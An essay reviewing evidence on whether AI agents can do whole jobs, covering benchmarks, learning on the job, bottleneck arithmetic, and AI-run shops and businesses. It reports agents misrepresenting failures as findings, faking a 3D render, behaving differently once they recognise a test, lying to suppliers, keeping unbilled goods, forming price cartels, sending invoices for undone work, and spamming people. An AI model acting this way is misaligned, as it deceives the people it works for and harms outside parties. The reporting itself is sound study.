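If 15% of OpenAI's delegated tasks of every length were impossible, agents would have finished 54% of the feasible two-to-four-hour tasks and 41% of the longer ones. Their 80% horizon on feasible work would be 34 minutes instead of 16. If 30% were impossible, the horizon would be 78 minutes, still only about a fifth of the roughly 6.6-hour benchmark horizon implied by Naam's matched ratio. Impossible requests could explain a large part of Naam's gap, but only if they were very common.

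Impossible requests don't disappear when AI takes over a job. A good employee who gets one says it can't be done, or finds out what the colleague really needed. If the agent just fails, somebody else has to do that.

The remaining criticism is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Anthropic hasn't published comparable success rates, but it has published an index in which Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, leading means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index weights tasks by human working time, and some of the ratings behind it come from Claude itself. The 26% can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, because an agent could lead a task and still need a person to rescue it twice.

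In an independent assessment, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, probably in large part because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. In any case, agents can speed up a company's research even if they need constant supervision. Anthropic's public models don't consistently outperform OpenAI's in the tests described below, so a very large difference between the two companies' agents is unlikely unless it comes from unreleased models.

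How the two sides measure time may matter as much as any of these. METR's human times are for people who are new to the project. OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human" would take. If its classifier estimates times for a researcher who knows the code, a task it puts at two hours might take one of METR's newcomers most of a day, and that difference would explain part of the gap.

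### Epoch AI tries to automate its own staff

Outside researchers can't see inside these companies, but they can test models on their own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant context and use the tools themselves. Each task had a list of the requirements a human employee would have to meet, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task.

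Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. The models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that called for judgement or picking up a style from examples. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

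One of Astra's mistakes would be dangerous in any job that involves reporting results. When running a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their text allowance so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, which would have misled anyone who read only the write-up. Fable 5.1's mistake was easier to catch, because its chart was so crowded that anyone could see it needed redoing.

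In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with six newer models. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest ECI scores.

That result slightly understates what AI can do, because Epoch had already removed a task that AI could handle. Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt most of the time, so Epoch partly automated that step and dropped it from the test. This makes sense if the aim is to track the work that remains. But if testers drop each task once AI masters it, AI will always appear unable to do the job until no tasks are left.

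We also can't easily tell how far 65% is from a pass. If a task has ten independent requirements and a model meets each one 65% of the time, it meets all ten only 1.3% of the time. To pass half of such tasks, it must meet each requirement 93% of the time. Scores like Epoch's can therefore rise for a long time while barely changing what an employer can hand over to AI, and then change it a lot quite quickly. Hong and colleagues expect something similar, with one task after another crossing the threshold, but they warn that the requirements models already meet may be the easy ones.

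### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, tests AI agents on freelance work that clients paid for. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. The projects include architecture, 3D modelling, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps. The agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered, and count it as a success only if it is at least as good.

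When the test came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or six out of 240. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The Decoder reports 16.1%.) Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable, so 15.8% may understate what the best agents can do now.

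Better models account for only part of the increase. The testers also improved the harness, giving agents a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours for each project. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back until it approved the result or the money ran out. Agents tend to overrate their own work, and the Center for AI Safety found that adding the second agent helped. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the other models, because it costs more to run. The larger budget is still only a quarter of the average price of a project.

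The failures look more like a weak professional's work than nonsense. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a different cut of stone. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier models' versions, but it had crude prongs that no jeweller would accept. GPT-5.5 had to model a bathroom and deliver realistic pictures of it. Its 3D model was misshapen and had no textures, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead.

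Everyone who opened the 3D file could see that the picture was misleading, which illustrates the difficulty of leaving the checking to AI. The testers built an AI judge and tuned it until its overall pass rate for four earlier models matched the human evaluators' rate, about 3%. On newer models, it passed far more projects than people did, 17.9% versus 6.25% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% versus 8.3% for Opus 4.8. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

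OpenAI's figures for its own researchers also come from an AI classifier. Software is easier to check than a bathroom design, and the classifier can use any reaction the researcher expressed. But if the classifier rates old models accurately and new ones too highly, it would exaggerate progress as well as the current level. I would want people to check a sample of the October tasks before I relied on the 46%.

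### Why the scores are so far apart

OpenAI's GDPval suggests a much more optimistic view than the Remote Labor Index. Patwardhan and colleagues took its tasks from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. In 2025, GPT-5's work was at least as good as the human expert's 39% of the time. A reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article puts the same model at 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, which would be four projects out of 240.

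The table sets out the main tests and what each one counts as a success. The scores are for different models and dates.

| Test | What the agent works from | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's delegated tasks | A researcher's own request | Finishing without human help, as judged by AI | 46% at two to four hours, 35% at four to eight |
| Epoch AI's staff work | A regular staff task, with context to find | Meeting every requirement for an employee | No model passed; the best met 65% of requirements in October |
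| Remote Labor Index | A client's brief and files | Work at least as good as the professional's | 15.8% (Fable 5) |
| GDPval | A task from an expert's own job | Work at least as good as the expert's | 39% (GPT-5) |
| GDPx | A specialist task in one of 11 fields | Depends on the field; all or nothing in finance and law | 19.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

The difference in task length is much too small to explain why agents scored 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. A GDPval task was worth about $398 of an expert's time, and a freelance project from the Index about $600. Within the Index, agents do no worse on projects that took people longer, and if anything slightly better. They can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or trying out a video game, but they can finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The Center for AI Safety therefore decided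 not to calculate a time horizon.

"Rising Tides" (Mertens et al., 2026), which collected thousands of evaluations from workers, also found a weak connection between task length and success. OpenAI's internal data show that success falls as tasks get longer, but most of that work is technical. The objection's second premise therefore holds best in software, where agents have progressed fastest, and worst in the varied office and creative work that people often use it to defend.

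The software an agent has to operate probably matters more. Much of the Remote Labor Index involves drawing, modelling or editing in programs built for a person with a mouse, and the Center for AI Safety considers this agents' weakest skill. According to the same reader's comment on why freelance projects failed when the test was new, the work was below a professional standard in 45.6% of cases and incomplete or malformed in 35.7%. An agent that can't play its own animation is unlikely to notice either problem.

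Tests also differ in how much the agent has to find out. According to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, reviewers of freelancers' tasks made sure the instructions and materials were complete. APEX-Agents, a test based on the work of bankers, consultants and lawyers, instead gives the agent many files and programs that are irrelevant to the task. Most real offices are like that but harder to work in, because some of what the agent needs isn't in a file. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that GDPval is badly out of date for this sort of reason. It appeared when agents were barely in use, and its tasks reflect that, though AI companies still quote it when they release a model.

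In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report results on their own test, which has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology. Scores depend heavily on whether one flaw fails the whole task. Finance and law use this all-or-nothing grading, and nearly every model scored exactly zero in both when the test came out in early November. They had to switch to partial credit to compare models in those fields.

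Both ways of grading are valid, but partial credit better reflects how useful an agent is as an assistant, and all-or-nothing grading better reflects how useful it would be working alone. For example, a contract with one bad clause may be worthless to a client who signs it unread but very helpful to a lawyer who was going to read it anyway. Much of the disagreement about whether AI can do office work comes from using scores that reflect one of these uses to argue about the other.

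On the full GDPx test, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% in late November, ahead of Fable 5.2 at 16.4%. The best score at the launch, less than four weeks earlier, was 12%. Some failures were caused by safety filters, which stop certain models from attempting tasks in biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment. These failures don't reflect the models' ability, but an employer in one of those fields would still have to count them.

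The choice of tasks can lower or raise scores. GDPx looked for tasks that today's models rarely solve, to leave room for future models to improve. APEX-Agents used language models to make some of its tasks harder. OpenAI's researchers, by contrast, have work to finish and little reason to give an agent something they expect it to get wrong. The same agent could easily score 19% on tasks selected for difficulty and 46% on tasks that people chose to delegate.

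Neither figure measures how much of a job AI can do. To estimate that, a researcher would have to sample from everything an employee does in a month, including five-minute favours and work nobody would think of delegating, and have the employee's manager judge the AI's results. Epoch's trial comes closest, but it covers a handful of tasks at one small organisation whose staff know AI unusually well.

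## What a job requires beyond its separate tasks

Suppose an AI agent could do every task on a bookkeeper's job description: post bills, reconcile accounts, build schedules and explain differences from the budget. It might still be unable to do the job, because job descriptions leave out some of what a job requires.

How much a list of tasks leaves out depends on how finely it divides the work. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), an economic model of automation, assumes that human work consists of "atomistic" tasks far smaller than the entries in O\*NET, the US database of occupations. On that assumption, even innovation only recombines old tasks, and a machine that could do all of them could do any job. But nobody tests agents on a list that fine. The usual tests give an agent a piece of work that somebody has already picked out and described.

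### What the job description leaves out

Someone has to decide what needs doing. When a company signs a lease, a good bookkeeper notices the new monthly payment and asks for the contract without being told to. If staff submit annual insurance bills wrongly three times in a year, the bookkeeper may also add a field to the form for the period a bill covers.

The bookkeeper also knows things about the firm and its people that nobody has written down. For example, one supplier often sends the same invoice twice, and the sales manager calls deals "nearly signed" months too early.

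Much of the work in a job is getting things from other people. In 2025 two Anthropic researchers predicted that by the end of 2026 a person could tell an agent to do their taxes. The agent would search their email and orders, chase people for invoices, ask about doubtful expenses and file the form. Most of those steps are easy, but they depend on people who reply late or send the wrong document. METR notes that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration. It therefore leaves open whether an agent with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project, even with the usual feedback from a manager.

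Finally, someone has to answer for the results. If the tax return is wrong, the authorities will pursue the company. A tribunal likewise held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's advice. An AI agent can explain an entry in the books, but it can't lose pay or a licence for getting it wrong. A better model wouldn't change that, but a different contract might help if, for example, an accounting firm could accept liability for books kept by AI, charge clients for the risk and audit a sample.

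### Why a project may be more than its parts

In Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, Steve Newman, one of the creators of Google Docs, argues that adding the missing items to the list wouldn't be enough. An engineer who finishes one part of a large project learns more about the rest of it. They may find a handy way to test the code, or have a small doubt that, along with 20 others, eventually makes them rethink the design. None of this learning takes place if a separate agent does each part and then loses its memory.

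The same can happen in the monthly close. Suppose one agent spreads an insurance premium over 12 months, another does the same for a software licence and a third for the rent. A person who handled all three might notice that a new manager is paying for everything a year in advance to get discounts, and warn the owner that the company will run short of cash in June. Each agent does its own task correctly, but none handles all three payments, so the owner gets no warning.

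Newman compares two of his own projects. Three people built the first version of Google Docs in about four months, or one person-year of work, and could keep the whole system in their heads. Scalyr, a service for analysing computer logs, took about 100 person-years. Its engineers had to review a month of faults to find one change that would prevent a whole category of them. After the largest customer left, the team took months to work out that its real advantage was something it had treated as a minor detail, then spent several years building on it. Newman says he couldn't have done this in 2005, and he expects agents that master one-year projects to struggle with larger ones too. He would call software engineering fully automated only when AI can handle projects of 100 person-years.

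One engineer's memories of two projects are weak evidence for a general rule, and few employees ever lead anything as large as Scalyr. A reader with experience of language-model research replied that a typical research project takes three or four months, and that even the big ones can be split well into smaller parts.

Cotra takes nearly the opposite view, that most long software projects are many shorter tasks put together. The C compiler and the Navier–Stokes proof support this for work a computer can check. But the agents that wrote the compiler didn't have to find out what customers wanted, or maintain the code for ten years. Newman and Cotra disagree mainly about how much of what people learn from a project can be written down for someone else.

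### Learning on the job

In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Karpathy, gave learning as his main reason for doubting early automation. He had spent more than 100 hours building tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help him write. These short, self-contained text tasks should suit a language model, but he rated the models five out of ten.

Patel was more troubled that they stayed at five. His human editors had become very good by noticing what worked with the audience. After he rewrote a few of its paragraphs, a model could pick up his preferences, but it lost them when the session ended. He thought that without continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience on the job, AI would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

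*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains why a model doesn't retain what it learns in a conversation. The model stores a huge amount of knowledge in its parameters, which are fixed after training. Its context window holds hundreds of pages, but nothing moves from the window to the parameters, so the window's contents are lost when the conversation ends.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied to Patel that this is a systems problem and that people hardly ever give a model all the relevant material from their work. His entire newsletter, 500,000 tokens by GPT-5 Pro's estimate, would have fitted into an existing model's context window, but he had never tried putting it there. He expected better memory and retrieval to produce something that feels like rapid adaptation by about 2027.

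Patel answers with an analogy to learning the saxophone. A student tries to play, writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to another beginner, who does the same. However long this continues, no beginner will play well at the first attempt. The analogy is convincing for skills such as editing video but weaker for bookkeeping, where much of what a new employee learns is facts that would fit in a file.

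In tests so far, notes have helped but have been unreliable. In the experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues, agents with a note correcting a stored error still got about a third of the later values wrong. Summaries lose reasons as well as rules. Patel found that Claude Code would undo an improvement the two had worked out together because the summary didn't explain the reason for it. In Penrose's year-long bookkeeping test, the models' accounts got further from the human accountant's over time, whereas a person would normally get better at the job, but carried-over errors probably explain much of that decline.

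If a new employee needs six months to become useful, perhaps an AI could keep six months of experience in a very long context window. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, considers this possibility and notes that Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, stores 320 kilobytes for each token in its context. At that rate, Lambert's 500,000 tokens would take up 160 gigabytes, more than the 140 gigabytes of the model's own parameters. Newer designs can use much less memory, and Patel doubts that architecture is the main obstacle.

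A model may also fail to learn from the material in its context window. Leading models had trouble picking up a style from examples when Epoch AI tried them on its own staff's work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel that models may get worse when they work with longer contexts than they were trained on.

**Retraining on workplace data.** Developers could instead update the model's parameters using data from its work. The coding tool Cursor already does this with its autocomplete, which handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions programmers accept. Cursor has so much data because every user's choices help train the same skill. A bookkeeping agent would have only 12 monthly closes a year to learn from at each company, and what it most needs to learn differs from one company to the next.

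One proposal for learning from so little data is on-policy self-distillation. At the end of a long session, the model has all its experience of the job in its context. The developer trains a fresh copy to make the same predictions without that context. The copy gets feedback on every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning may give one grade for a whole task. The method requires no automatic test of success, but the model must have learned the right things during the session. If it has wrongly concluded that the owner never grants extra time to pay, the copy will learn the same mistake.

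It is also hard for an agent to practise a job in advance. A developer can easily check whether an agent ordered the right item from a website, but can't send a thousand agents through the same checkout, because the site would detect and block them. Developers can build imitations of common websites, but this takes a lot of labour. Imitating one firm's customers, managers and unwritten agreements would be much harder, and developers can't rerun a real month of work to see what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

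The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Patel in 2025, thought human and machine learning differed only in degree. People, like models, learn by noticing what went well or badly. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but they are improving at both. Greenblatt also thought models failed at most useful work for other reasons, since they couldn't yet match people on three-hour software tasks. Models have since overcome much of that weakness in software, so learning may now limit them more there than it did when he wrote.

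Retraining a model for each employer could be expensive, and it would make the model's reliability harder to confirm. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), a model runs efficiently only when it handles thousands of requests at once. A large company could keep its own retrained copy busy, but an individual might pay more than 100 times as much for computing, unless the learning fits into a small add-on to a shared model. Employers would also find it harder to know when to stop reviewing the work. Strictly, an agent should repeat the long run of faultless tasks that confirms its reliability whenever its parameters change, so an agent that learns every day would never finish the test.

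Patel still thinks the problem is real. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, a conversation from 24 November 2026, he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". He has changed his mind about how long it will last. In December 2025 he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, because he thinks AI will soon do AI research as well as the best people and greatly speed up further progress.

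Patel now accepts the objection's fourth premise, that much work depends on knowledge gained on the job, but rejects the fifth, that the gaps will last. His argument requires researchers, human or AI, to find measurable targets that lead to better learning. Cindy Wu, a critic he quotes, says that turning vague goals into such targets is most of the work. Patel suggests measuring how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. That would test learning directly, but a game has clear scores, unlike work in an unfamiliar office.

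### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

If people still have to do part of a job, that part limits how much the job as a whole can speed up. Suppose AI does a share s of the work k times faster and people do the rest at their old pace. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If the monthly close takes a bookkeeper 20 hours and an agent does 16 of them instantly, four hours remain, so the close is five times faster. No further improvement on that 80% of the work can raise the figure. If the agent needs a tenth of the time the bookkeeper spent on those 16 hours of work, the close is only 3.6 times faster. If the agent is instant but someone spends two hours checking its work, the close is 3.3 times faster. A tenfold gain requires AI to do at least 90% of the work, and a hundredfold gain at least 99%.

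The share of work that AI does has to be measured against the whole job, and it is easy to overestimate. Another reader of Newman's article reported that AI wrote more than 90% of their code without speeding up their work at all, because writing code was only a small part of the job.

Amdahl's law is about time. The economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, from 1993, is about quality. It takes its name from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In its simplest form, the value of the output is proportional to the product of the quality of every task:

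Y = A × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Here A is the value of a perfect result, and each q is between zero and one. With ten tasks at a quality of 95%, the output is worth 60% of a perfect result. If one task's quality drops to 50%, the output is worth 32%. Raising any of the other nine to 99% then adds about half as much value as it would have before the drop. For example, excellent reconciliations are worth little to an owner if the estimate of unpaid bills in the accounts is badly wrong.

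*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds the assumption that a worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. Suppose a worker does five tasks at 90% quality each. Multiplied together, these make the output worth 59% of what perfect work would be worth. If a machine does one task at 80% and the other four stay at 90%, the output falls to 52%. But if the extra time lets the worker raise those four to 94%, it rises to 62%, so a machine that does a task worse than the worker can still be worth using.

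In the model, firms may also have to automate several tasks together before automation is profitable, so adoption can come in jumps even if AI improves smoothly. Partial automation can also raise workers' pay, because the tasks they still do become more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb therefore argue that indices that average the AI exposure of a job's tasks overstate how many workers AI will displace. Workers have this protection only if some task is left for them to concentrate on.

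### Two studies of programmers

Programmers were among the first to use agents heavily, so their work is a good place to look for bottlenecks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had told them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double.

The firm kept up by relying less on human review, which might otherwise have become the bottleneck. After the order, AI-written pull requests were larger than others, with a median of 66 changed lines against 41, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. If output exactly doubled, people reviewed about 50% more pull requests than before, but the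 number that no person reviewed rose to nearly six times its earlier level.

Quality didn't obviously suffer. Developers accepted AI-written changes as often as other changes. They made 1.8 times as many changes as before and later undid 1.4 times as many, so the share undone fell by about a fifth. These are weak measures of quality, though. He and colleagues point out that the acceptance rate means less once review becomes lenient or automated, and developers undo a change only if somebody notices a fault in it.

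More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and compared those who took up AI tools with similar developers. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved changes to the code, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%.

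Amdahl's law can reproduce those numbers. If commits measure the speed of coding, AI made coding 2.8 times faster. Releases would then rise by 30% if coding took up 36% of the work behind a release. Even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%. This is a rough illustration, because agents may commit their work in smaller pieces. In that case, coding sped up by less than 2.8 times and accounts for more than 36% of the work.

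Demirer and colleagues also blame human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that neither replaces the other well. Under economists' standard formula, even unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26% if human effort stayed fixed and both kinds of effort started with equal weight.

A study of four app marketplaces found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage. One explanation, based on the O-ring model, is that the extra apps were well coded but nobody had worked out what users wanted. But people have limited time for apps, so total usage might have stayed flat even if the new ones were excellent. The fact that releases rose less than the amount of code is better evidence of a bottleneck, though some of the extra code may belong to products that hadn't come out yet.

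### Redesigning the job around AI

A bottleneck may come from how a firm organises its work, which the firm can change. The company that doubled its pull requests did so when it moved much of its reviewing to AI. If it had required a person to approve every change, it would have needed more than twice as much human review.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* explains why the gains from such changes might come suddenly. An agent that can read bills but not post them saves little, because a person has to take over after each one. If it can also post and reconcile them, nobody has to step in until the end. The gain from improving one step therefore depends on whether AI can also do the neighbouring steps, and much of it comes only when AI can do several in a row. On this theory, a 30% increase in releases could be an early result and a poor guide to what the same firms will gain once they have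 reorganised.

Redesigning the work can also supply some of what an agent lacks. An owner can record every promise to a customer in a shared system, and a company can refuse bills that don't state the period they cover. An advertisement on Patel's podcast describes software that gives contractors an email address just for invoices and drafts a payment for each one. Patel no longer has to hunt for invoices, though he still reviews the payments. Changes like these help most with facts and paperwork, and would do less for the engineer who has to recognise that a seemingly minor detail is the company's main advantage.

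Reorganising a business to use a new technology can take much longer than inventing the technology. Automatic telephone switching was at first profitable only in larger markets, because connecting calls was closely linked to many other parts of the telephone business. Software firms can move faster, since their work is already on computers and they can try a new way of reviewing code on one team. A bookkeeping firm, besides reorganising itself, would need hundreds of clients to change how they send bills and record promises. A new firm could make those changes a condition of taking on a client.

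## Jobs and businesses that have been handed to AI

Founders can organise a new business around AI from its first day. Andon Labs, an AI research start-up in San Francisco, has tried this with vending machines, a shop and a café. It started with a simulated business, where mistakes lost no real money.

### A simulated vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. The agent chose products, emailed wholesalers, set prices and kept track of stock. A second agent stood in for the person who would fill the machine and collect the cash. GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula determined sales from the price, the weather and the day of the week. Each step was easy, but a run could last 2,000 messages and more than 200 days of simulated time.

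Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock. A person who tried the simulation once, for five hours, finished with $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended at $476 with no sales, and every model had runs that collapsed. The scoring was also generous, because it counted unsold stock at its wholesale price. Of the ten runs by Sonnet and the runner-up, o3-mini, only one ended with more cash than it started with.

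Most collapses began when the agent assumed on the morning of a supplier's delivery date that the goods had arrived, though they sometimes came later in the day. Its attempt to fill the machine then failed, and it looked for an elaborate explanation when it only needed to check again later. In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed, saw that the $2 fee continued, and reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. In another, o3-mini described its tool calls for about 1,300 messages instead of making them.

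These failures look more like the result of unchecked assumptions, which also ruin many command-line tasks. Running out of memory doesn't explain them. Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after the history it could see had reached its maximum length, and GPT-4o mini did worse when it could see more of its history.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a longer and harsher test that lasts a simulated year. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, others go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds, although agents now have better tools for notes and reminders. The final score counts only money in the bank. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance, $15,515. The top models kept working at a steady rate all year, so the newest models seem to have overcome the decline seen in the first test.

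They still don't run the business especially well. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year, four times Astra's result, though the figure doesn't come from anyone actually playing. The best score has risen linearly by about $822 a month, and at that rate it would take almost five years to reach $63,000. But a vending machine can only sell so much, so earnings are a poor guide to how fast the models' abilities are growing.

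Success in the simulation doesn't closely follow success at other work. Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place on tasks from Epoch AI's own staff but made only $5,422 in the simulation. Its successor, Fable 5.2, ranked 12th in November. According to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the model identified the simulation as a test and recalled details from the Vending-Bench paper. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Some of this caution was reasonable, since the simulation does include dishonest suppliers. But if signs of a test change a model's behavior, its simulated results could be better or worse than its results in a real shop.

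Some of the more capable models also make money dishonestly. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its old one had charged about 21% less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol, which came second with $14,428, kept goods it hadn't been charged for. When agents ran competing vending machines in the same place, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Astra earned the most without telling any lies that Andon Labs could find, so a high score doesn't require dishonesty. The score doesn't account for dishonesty, but a real owner could lose suppliers or end up in court because of it.

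Researchers built many similar simulations in 2026. *AutoVend* (2026) lists simulations of an online shop, a supermarket and a group of up to four online stores that share a warehouse, and adds one of a vending business with several sites. These tests score agents mainly by the money they make, which is easy to measure but can hide misconduct and luck.

### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a small automated shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that Claudius lost money and that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value.

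In the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius newer models and software for keeping track of customers. It also added a second machine in San Francisco and opened shops in New York and London. Anthropic reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared as the phase went on. We can't tell how much of this improvement came from better models, because Anthropic also kept changing the rest of the system. The source of the improvement may not matter to an employer, as long as the whole system works.

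Claudius remained easy to manipulate, and The Decoder also mentions legal problems. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded another AI-run machine, which Andon Labs had helped set up, to give away its entire stock. Office workers who enjoy tricking an AI are more difficult customers than most, but a public shop can't choose its customers, and a trick that works once can spread quickly.

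These businesses were also tiny. By August 2025, Andon Labs' seven machines had sold just over $14,000 of goods in total, according to the company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). That is about $2,000 per machine, before costs.

### A shop with human employees

Running Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026, was a much bigger job. Its manager is Luna, an agent that runs on Claude models. The podcast episode *World's first AI store manager* describes how Luna had a budget of $100,000, haggled with suppliers and hired staff.

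In August, Luna decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written the shop's lateness policy but had forgotten it, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026) explains that the staff handbook had disappeared from the agent's working memory. The same weakness makes agents break rules after compaction. Pandey's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (2026) reports that people reviewed the dismissal and carried it out. So Luna managed the shop day to day, but people still reviewed the decision with the greatest legal risk.

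The business has done badly. A reporter from the local news site SFGATE visited in September and found no customers, and the shop was losing money fast, according to Slashdot. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing Andon Labs. A human manager might also have failed, but Luna's job included deciding what the shop was for.

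Andon Labs' café in Stockholm had a better start. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers its first two weeks under an agent named Mona. Andon Labs had signed the lease, and Mona had a budget and full authority over operations. A new café in the news can expect curious visitors for two weeks, so this is little evidence of how well Mona would run it for a year.

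### Businesses that AI had to invent

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how three models each started five real businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 apiece and no human help. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, a browser and email. The agents couldn't send unsolicited messages, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to sell something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

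All 15 businesses that AI models ran in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money, and together they made only 12 sales. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the sales, from businesses such as same-day funeral programmes, and lost an average of $203 per business. Gemini 4 Neon made the other sale and lost an average of $256. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but ranked first because it lost only $89. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), it had concluded that doing nothing would be the most profitable choice, which Andon Labs attributes more to pessimism than to data.

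The test had no human comparison, but few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours either. The more interesting result is that Fable 5.2, which had done poorly in the simulated shop, found real customers for four of its five ideas. With so few sales, that could be partly luck.

Agents behaved worse in an earlier trial with looser rules. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave each of seven agents $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None of them made any. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it hadn't done, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and spammed them. The models cost around $2,800 to run, while the agents spent about $360 on transactions.

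Almost all of these agents also chose to spend most of their time asleep, one for more than 40 hours in a row. Agents seem to have trouble finding things to do when nothing forces them to act. In the original Vending-Bench, removing the daily fee didn't help GPT-4o mini sell more, because it tended to just wait for the next day. Luna also had difficulty acting without a direct prompt, according to Pandey. An employee who did only what others asked would be a weak shop manager but could be good at answering customers' questions, because every case starts with a request.

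### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known firm to have handed customer service to AI. Its assistant, built on OpenAI's models, handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total, and resolved them in less than two minutes on average, according to CX Dive. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents.

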